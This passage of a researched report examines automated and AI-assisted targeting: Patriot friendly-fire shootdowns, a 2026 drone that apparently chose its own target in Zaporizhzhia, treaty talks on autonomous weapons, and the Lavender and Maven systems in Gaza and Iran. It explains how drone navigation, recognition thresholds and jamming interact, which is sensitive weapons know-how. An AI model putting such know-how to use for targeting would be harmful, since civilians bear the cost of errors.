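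| Chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft | False alarms at 1 in 10,000 | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 flights | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 million observations | 100 | 92% |
| 5 million observations | 500 | 98% |

The larger numbers call for some caution because observations of the same aircraft are not independent. A Tornado with a dead transponder does not answer any query, so ten false alarms might concern one aircraft. A crew may also take repeated alarms as confirmation.

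The actual record was better than the assumed rate, with two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board's summary gives no total for false alarms, which may have outnumbered shootdowns because a crew or the software could catch a mistake before firing. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, but this includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at. Hawley's count of two in 11, or 18%, better measures how often the batteries fired at the wrong target.

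The software labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a label that was even less likely to be correct. All nine enemy missiles that Patriots engaged were ballistic missiles. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every such label was false, however rarely the software made the mistake. Tighter criteria could have reduced the number of false labels.

The same error rate would matter far less in a much larger attack. With 900 incoming missiles and 4.1 false alarms, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false, and a crew that paused to question every alarm might be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003.

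### Crews who trusted the machine

Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to a review by Hawley's laboratory.

Hawley found that the Army had trusted the automation without good evidence that it was trustworthy. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, and it then put less experienced people at the controls and gave them less training. The Army's own board of inquiry complained that the remaining training consisted largely of "rote drills". Crews learned to carry out procedures correctly but got little practice at judging when the software might be wrong, which reinforced automation bias.

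Hawley also doubts that better training would be enough. People are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and they need time to work out what is happening when it fails. He considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, in a paper that stayed unpublished until Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) released it as *The Human Side of Automation*. He reports that a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley is the only source for this remark, which favors him, but the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army trained crews to trust the software.

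*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon developed Patriot. Soldiers got to test new software only near the end, when fundamental changes had become too expensive. Testers had already discovered that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or added it to operator training. Mode 4 had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. More experienced crews would still have had very little time and information to overrule the software. Hawley criticizes military procurement in much the same way, but *Machine Failing* relies heavily on his work, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other.

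### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed them from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

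Other changes were less drastic. The Army added satellite radio links to battalion command posts and improved the identification software, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The RAF's commander recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over each battery.

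Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching trainees to question the software's labels. But by 2017 it hadn't lengthened training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept appearing in operational tests, especially when events didn't go as planned.

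### The missiles that Patriot stopped

The Army defends Patriot by saying that it intercepted all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged and undoubtedly saved many lives. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and found that none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were easier to intercept because they were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991. But their short range made them harder to stop, as did the need to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

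Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, called the Army's claim of a perfect record, nine out of nine, "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports her argument that the Army's own records showed 23 Iraqi launches. But a battery has no reason to fire at a missile that will land harmlessly, and Central Command said Patriots had held their fire against six missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Army's figure is a strong result for the missiles that Patriot engaged, but it doesn't mean that Patriot stopped everything Iraq fired.

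Failing to fire can also be deadly. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation against large missile attacks. The nine intercepts are good evidence for automatic defence against ballistic missiles, but they don't show that the two shootdowns were unavoidable. Patriot fired at the Tornado under its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which could have been tightened without changing the criteria for ballistic missiles.

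### A bounded and traceable failure

Patriot's software lost nothing when a human vetoed a shot, unlike the drone in Hamilton's story. People could contain the danger by withdrawing the batteries' permission to fire. After the Air Force did so, no Patriot fired again during the invasion. The software also did not change with experience, so investigators could examine the same rules that were in use that night.

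The British board that investigated the Tornado shootdown had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. It could compare the aircraft's descent with the Patriot's written criteria for identifying missiles and see why they matched. A system that has learned its own way of recognising missiles may have no such list for investigators to read.

The public also learned a good deal, but slowly and incompletely. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, placed the British summary in the House of Commons Library about 14 months after the Tornado was lost. Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003) reported that an Army general announced the nine intercepts in October 2003 while officials withheld the supporting data. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, partly because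 its commander had asked for a review. Its spokeswoman did not know what the review concluded. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its report, and the full version is classified.

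## The drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia in 2026

A Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators think that people sent it to a petrol station and that its own software then picked something there to hit, but it crashed into a building on the way. The drone apparently had no radio link, so nobody could have overruled its software, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have done for about a minute.

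### The strike

Zaporizhzhia is less than 20 kilometres from the front line. The drone, a small fixed-wing Molniya that Russia mass-produces, was flying in a group of about six. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избра целта си*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their wounds.

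Nearly everything the public knows about the strike comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Its reporters relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Other outlets mostly retell that investigation, so they provide little independent confirmation.

### How the drone could find its way and its target

Jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable near the front. A drone can instead estimate its position from its speed and heading, but small errors add up. If its heading is off by two degrees, it drifts about 35 metres to the side for every kilometre it flies, or 700 metres over 20 kilometres.

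Visual navigation corrects the drift with pictures. Before launch, someone loads images of the terrain along the route, each tied to known coordinates. During the flight, a camera repeatedly photographs the ground, and software compares features such as road junctions and the corners of roofs with the stored images. The best match gives the drone's position, and the autopilot steers back towards the route. American Tomahawk cruise missiles have used a version of this technique since the 1980s. A drone that has only visual navigation flies to a place that people picked and explodes there, so it does not choose its own target.

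Object recognition takes over near the end of the flight. A trained network marks the objects in each video frame and gives each one a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software ignores objects that aren't on its target list or that score too low, picks one of the rest, and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture until impact.

Suppose the minimum score is 0.6, and the network scores a propane tank at 0.9 and a garden water tank, which it mistakes for a propane tank, at 0.5. The drone flies at the propane tank. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. If the sheeting lowers the real propane tank's score to 0.4, the drone finds nothing to attack. But if the developers had set the minimum at 0.45 weeks earlier, perhaps to waste fewer drones, the drone would attack the water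 tank.

With most AI-guided drones in this war, a pilot watches live video, picks out a truck, and locks the software onto it. The software then only has to follow that truck for the last stretch of the flight, which it can do even if the link fails. A self-targeting drone instead carries a description of a kind of object and can select any object that matches it as a target.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) slightly overstates the drone's autonomy in its title. According to the Ukrainian account, people chose the city, the petrol station and the time of the attack, and the software chose among the objects at the station. A Russian officer could describe this as picking an aim point within a target that humans had already selected. However, the people who launched the drone did not know exactly which object it would dive at, and that uncertainty is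 central to the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon.

### What investigators found and what they inferred

The evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns the drone that killed the three people, and some concerns other drones of the same type.

| Reported finding | Inference | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator's signals, and no radio traffic from the group | Nobody steered the drone in flight | Strong, but a drone on a preset route would look the same |
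| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI software | The drone processed video on board | Strong for two other drones; for this one it rests on Ukrainian officials |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone navigated by camera | Good, if the officials describe the files correctly |
| Code that lists kinds of object to attack | The drone could select its own target | The best evidence for self-targeting, though Ukrainian experts are the source |
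| A dive towards the petrol station | The software had selected a propane tank | Weak, because the drone never reached a tank |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news site's summary of the investigation, says that the reporters saw and photographed the computers inside two drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukrainian officials say they could read the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike because it had no encryption, but they haven't given the public a way to check this.

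The missing antenna does not prove that the drone chose its own target. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone following a pre-programmed route could also do without one. The Jetson computer is not proof either, since it could handle only navigation or keep tracking a target that a pilot had chosen. Only the code distinguishes a self-targeting drone from these simpler designs. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the software as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

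The code shows only what the drone was able to do. To establish what it did on 6 July, investigators would need a record from the flight, such as the last video frames with the software's labels on them. No such record is public. A weapon's target is usually checked by looking at what it hit, but this drone hit a wall, which doesn't show what it was aiming at.

The widely repeated claim that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting comes from Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the think tank CSIS. Tom's Hardware and The Insider present this as her finding, but in Rzeczpospolita's version she says it would be the first case if the findings hold up. Her caution seems right, because Ukraine gains from publicity about Russian autonomous weapons and Russia hasn't publicly confirmed the claim. But Ukrainian officials have also admitted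 to testing similar weapons, and they would have had little reason to admit this if they only wanted to embarrass Russia. The drone very likely flew without a pilot, and it could probably choose a target. It is unknown whether it had already chosen one when it crashed.

### Did the choice of target cause the deaths?

The three people died because the drone failed to fly over or around a building. A drone without recognition software, flying to fixed coordinates along the same path, could have hit the same wall. A pilot with live video might have seen the building and pulled up, although piloted drones crash into buildings too. The deaths therefore had more to do with the lack of a pilot than with the software's choice of a propane tank as the target.

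The two can't be separated completely. Once the software picks an object, the steering program steers the drone to reduce the distance to it, and if the program tracks only that distance, nothing makes it avoid a wall or the people beneath it. This is a small, real-world version of the misspecified objective in Hamilton's story. It could explain the crash, but so could a gust of wind, a late turn or an error in the terrain images. Nobody has published the code that would show whether the drone could avoid obstacles.

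Someone chose to send an experimental weapon to a petrol station beside an apartment building, and that human decision matters most. If everything had worked, the drone would have set off a propane tank in the same neighbourhood and might have killed more people than it did. Better recognition software would have made that outcome more likely.

The choice of target could still be the main danger in other attacks. Patriot's software mistook a Tornado for a missile, and a drone searching a wide area for trucks could similarly mistake an ambulance for one. The Zaporizhzhia strike is poor evidence about that risk because, as far as anyone knows, the drone didn't misidentify anything.

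### Earlier claims from Ukraine and Libya

Ukraine may have killed people with self-targeting drones two years earlier. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns on the eastern front. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. Kokhanovskyy claimed the drones killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

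Smith reports in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that he also said nobody had a connection to the drones once that mode began, not even a video feed. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The mode gave the software far more freedom than the Molniya had, because people chose only the area and the software chose whom to attack there. It also relied on the assumption that everyone in the area was an enemy fighter, and a soldier trying to surrender would have had nobody to surrender to.

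Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living and was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event, so he had reasons to make the test sound impressive. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated his account as unconfirmed in August. The claim has some support from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, since Tom's Hardware includes the 2024 killings in its summary of what he told the New York Times. Fedorov also described newer Ukrainian tests against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

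The best-known earlier case is even less certain. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and autonomous weapons against retreating convoys in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, and wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It attributed no particular death to a Kargu-2 and offered no evidence that the ones in Libya were choosing their own targets at the time, though many news outlets took the report to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to. The Zaporizhzhia case is much better documented, with named victims, a known time and place, and reported code, but one side in the war holds most of the documentation.

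### Why jamming and cheap parts spread autonomy

Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a drone is 20 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is 400 (20²) times as strong at the drone as the operator's. Directional antennas and relay aircraft can reduce this disadvantage, but a remotely piloted drone still tends to have its worst connection near the target, where the pilot most needs to see. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

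Both armies have responded by automating navigation and sometimes the last seconds of an attack, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect for defenders who listen for radio signals, and it has no link for them to jam. The group of Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia sent out no radio traffic.

Jamming doesn't explain why the Molniya would need to choose its own target, since a petrol station doesn't move and the Russian operators could have marked one tank on an aerial photograph before launch. Perhaps visual navigation would bring the drone only to within tens of metres, so it needed recognition software to find something worth hitting. Another reason may be that crews who launch drones in waves save time if they don't have to mark an aim point for each one. Armies that want to keep a person in control despite jamming can use drones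 that unspool a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's signals and can't be jammed. Both Russia and Ukraine fly these drones, though the spool adds weight and limits the range.

The hardware is fairly easy to get. Versions of the Jetson Orin start at $249, and Nvidia says it makes them for students, developers and startups. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons: the Molniya, the V2U (an attack drone that Russia has used since February 2025), an upgraded Shahed and the S-71M cruise missile. The Insider reports that the module in the cruise missile dated from March 2025, well after Western governments had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

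Stopping the supply would be difficult. American export controls cover the large AI chips used in data centres but not small modules like this one, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the modules in Russia but can't track them after a sale, and many resellers offer used ones. The Insider cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. A government could control the modules more strictly, but hobbyists also use them to build robots. Meanwhile, defenders have to spend heavily, and Zaporizhzhia now has about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting.

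### Which rule would have forbidden this weapon

Humanitarian law already applied to the strike. It requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. If the petrol station served only civilians, the attack was illegal whether a person or a program chose the target. If Russian commanders believed that Ukrainian forces refuelled there, they still had to consider the risk to the people next door. New rules would matter mainly if they banned the weapon regardless of what commanders believed.

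The most prominent proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would not have covered this drone, because the Molniya was searching for propane tanks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit weapons that react to the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people. Ukraine's quadcopters would have violated that prohibition if Kokhanovskyy described them accurately.

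A less famous ICRC proposal fits the case much better. It would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. An ordinary petrol station isn't one of these. It can become a lawful target only because of its location or how an army uses or plans to use it, and its status can change within hours. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. Recognition software can identify a bus or a propane tank, but it can't determine who is using it that day. Earlier drafts of the international rules contained this restriction, but it was gone by the summer of 2026, and in August the ICRC asked states to restore it.

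Rules on reliability would have addressed the collision more directly. The summer draft called for weapons to be predictable and reliable, and for testing in realistic and varied environments. A drone that can't reliably avoid an apartment building should fail such a test. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final September version dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes.

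The same draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. That rule might have covered the Molniya, but Russia could reply that it had sent a small explosive charge to a single address, which limited the effects more tightly than many artillery barrages do.

None of these rules would have bound Russia without its consent, but they would have made the violation easier to establish and put pressure on suppliers and allies. Outsiders can also apply a clear limit on targets more easily than a standard of reliability, because they can see that a drone attacked a petrol station without reading its code.

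### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have been discussing such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The UN General Assembly has no such veto, and support there has been broad for years. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counted 161 states in support of a 2024 resolution. In 2025 the Assembly called on members of the convention to finish elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes that resolution as a call to negotiate. These resolutions create political pressure but don't oblige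 any state to accept a treaty.

The convention's group of governmental experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. In the report, the group described what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirmed that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, but left open whether the eventual rules would be binding. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations at the time, including 70 members of the convention, about 55% of its membership.

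The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was supposed to decide the next step. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. In September, Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, had also listed India among the main opponents, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

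Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one as a compromise, its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni expects them to work out which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

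Opponents of a treaty mainly argue publicly that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that autonomy could make attacks more precise. Russia, India and the United States doubted the need for a new treaty in 2021, and Washington had already cited precision as a benefit, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Campaigners suspect that these governments object because they are investing in the weapons. The United States, whose policy allows autonomous weapons, would give up more under a treaty than a country that has none.

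The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but doesn't think it answers every question. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) disputes the claim that more precise weapons protect civilians, citing today's most technologically advanced wars, where it sees widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair reason to distrust sales pitches, but those wars involve many weapons, so they don't show the effect of autonomy alone. The ICRC also wants states to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons before armies adopt them widely, as states did with blinding lasers. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because blinding lasers were never as useful to armies as drones that can fly through jamming. Several European states have recently left the treaty that bans landmines because they feel threatened by Russia.

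Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiations immediately. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

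States that want stricter rules could also negotiate outside the convention. The chair of the expert talks, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March that some might pursue a separate treaty if the Geneva process failed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. A separate treaty could restore the limit to military objectives by nature, since opponents would not be there to block it. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and so might Ukraine, which is testing these weapons against an enemy that uses them.

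## Machine-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only recommends targets, because a person still orders the strike. The Israeli army in Gaza and the US military in Iran have both used such decision-support systems on a large scale. In both cases, insiders told reporters that people relied too heavily on the software.

### Lavender in Gaza

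*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a system that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The article, written for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The army trained Lavender on data about known members, and the system then looked for similar features in everyone else, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. The army had to choose the cut-off score at which a person became a target. Lowering it from 80 to 70, for example, would add people to the list without any new information about them. One officer said the number of targets kept changing because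 it depended on where the army set the cut-off.

+972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or why the system had marked each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man.

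The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

### Errors and review hours

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Going through the whole list at 20 seconds per name takes about 206 hours of work. More careful review quickly becomes expensive:

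| Time per name | Officer-hours for 37,000 names | Eight-hour days for a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2.6 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 39 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 463 |

The 3,700 is an estimate of how many people were wrongly listed, not how many were killed, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. If "several hundred" means 300, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A lower cut-off than the one used in the check would probably have raised the error rate.

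As with Patriot, a small error rate across a large population does a lot of damage. Gaza had about 2.3 million people before the war. To put 3,700 wrong names on the list, the software only had to misidentify about one in every 600 people who weren't militants.

A twenty-second check that the target is a man catches only the women on the list. It would not expose the other mistakes Abraham's sources mentioned, which involved police officers, civil-defence workers, militants' relatives and men who happened to be using a militant's old phone. Out of 100 strikes on supposed junior militants, ten would be aimed at the wrong man. With a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike, the army would have accepted up to 200 other civilian deaths in those ten strikes. That is the most the reported rules allowed, and actual deaths could have been far fewer.

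### Israel's denial and the evidence since

The army denied using AI to mark people as targets. It told Abraham that an analyst had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful, and it told the Guardian that the supposed system was only a database.

The head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, had already publicly described a very similar system in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Abraham cites. He said the software found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and that the army had used it in 2021. He presented it as an aid to intelligence officers, but his account is hard to reconcile with the claim that Israel has no system of this kind.

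Other evidence also supports the reported casualty limits. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but insisted that it followed the law.

The figures of 37,000 names, 90% accuracy and 20 seconds of review per target still depend on the anonymous officers Abraham interviewed. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage doesn't independently confirm the figures. The officers and the army agree that a person approved each target but disagree about how much that person checked, and only the army has the records that could settle the question.

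### Maven and the Iran war

The American system, Maven Smart System, is made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data so that commanders can follow an operation from choosing targets to striking them. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account of Maven's role in the 2026 war against Iran. It draws on unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry.

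US and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Officials said much of that work took several minutes with Maven. Reviewers now work after Maven has processed the original intelligence, so what they see depends partly on what went into Maven.

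Less is public about language models. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that US defence and intelligence agencies would be able to use Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's software. When the war began, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Claude for intelligence assessments and to help identify targets, despite a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. That reporting doesn't show what Claude did with any particular target. A language model can summarise a long file quickly, but if the file wrongly describes a school as a naval base, the summary will probably repeat the error.

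### The strike on the school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

There is no final count of the dead. An Iranian ambassador quoted in early March said that 150 students had died (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Iranian state media gave a total of 168 (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). In April the prosecutor in Minab lowered the toll to 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the 156 as 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and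 a teacher's unborn child. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

Some people doubted the early figures, including the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, she pointed out that they all came from the Iranian government and asked what boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so "girls' school" was probably a mistake in the early coverage. The UN mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it is unlikely to be speaking for Tehran. But The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* attributes the rounded toll to Iranian officials, so the two later counts may share a source. The best available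 estimate is a total close to 156.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Stewart and Ali reported within days that US investigators thought it had, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The government still hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

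In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that American forces had been reckless about whether the building was civilian. A finding of recklessness does not mean that they knew it was a school. The mission is not a court, though courts can use its findings. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a White House spokeswoman said that Iran was the only party that had committed war crimes.

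Hegseth had announced the Pentagon's investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". By mid-October the report had been nearly complete for months. His advisers planned to hold it back until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. As the provision is described, the Pentagon could put off the deadline by not declaring the report complete.

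### What part AI played

The error in the target file predated the war. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and painted walls. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The site was entered into Maven with that label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

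Officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike because some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if staff relied on Maven for a check it was never designed to make.

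There is no public evidence that AI mistook the school for a military building in an image, or that Maven chose it without human involvement. It's also unclear whether software or staff moved the site up the list. DeCamp and The Straits Times repeat the finding about AI, but both rely on Bloomberg. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the finding depends on the accounts of unnamed officials.

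Outdated files have caused such mistakes without any AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had picked the wrong building, and that the databases meant to prevent this still had the embassy at its old address. The strongest case that AI mattered at Minab is that software that prepares a target list in minutes lets commanders attack more sites on the first day, so each site gets less attention unless they also add reviewers.

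Hegseth had cut the Pentagon staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. None of these staff looked at the Minab site. If mapping the civilians around a target takes two hours, 1,000 targets take 2,000 hours, which is 25 eight-hour days for a team of ten and 250 for one person. Even the full team would have had to choose which sites to check, but a large building next to a base would have been a sensible place to start. The officials say it's unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school.

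### Would better-connected software have caught it?

Supporters of systems like Maven can fairly reply that the Minab strike is a reason to use more software. The evidence was in an analyst's note, in commercial satellite images and on the school's own website, but nobody brought it together before the strike. Software could compare the date of each target's file with the latest images, search other databases for notes about the same coordinates, and hold back any target if these sources conflict. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature has already caught some.

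Minab is close to an ideal case for such a tool because the changes were visible from above and had been there for years. It would be much harder to catch an error in a file that became outdated only yesterday, when a refugee family arrived. The tool would also have needed access to the system that held the 2019 note, and someone would have needed enough time and authority to act on the warning.

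Whether the software makes strikes safer also depends on how people respond to it. In a hypothetical list with 20 outdated files, reviewers would find 10 and the software would find 18.

| Who checks | Outdated files that get through, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 10 |
| Software only | 2 |
| Both, independently | 1 |
| Neither, because reviewers assume the software does it | 20 |

Reviewers with good software do much better than reviewers alone, even if having it makes them less careful. The worst outcome comes from trusting a check that doesn't exist, and the officials' description of some Central Command staff sounds much like this. There is therefore a good case for better-connected software, provided that users know exactly what it checks. Such software also gives commanders less excuse for failing to verify a target. The UN mission said the United States had "failed in its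 obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and quick automatic checks make more verification feasible.

### Experiments on automation bias

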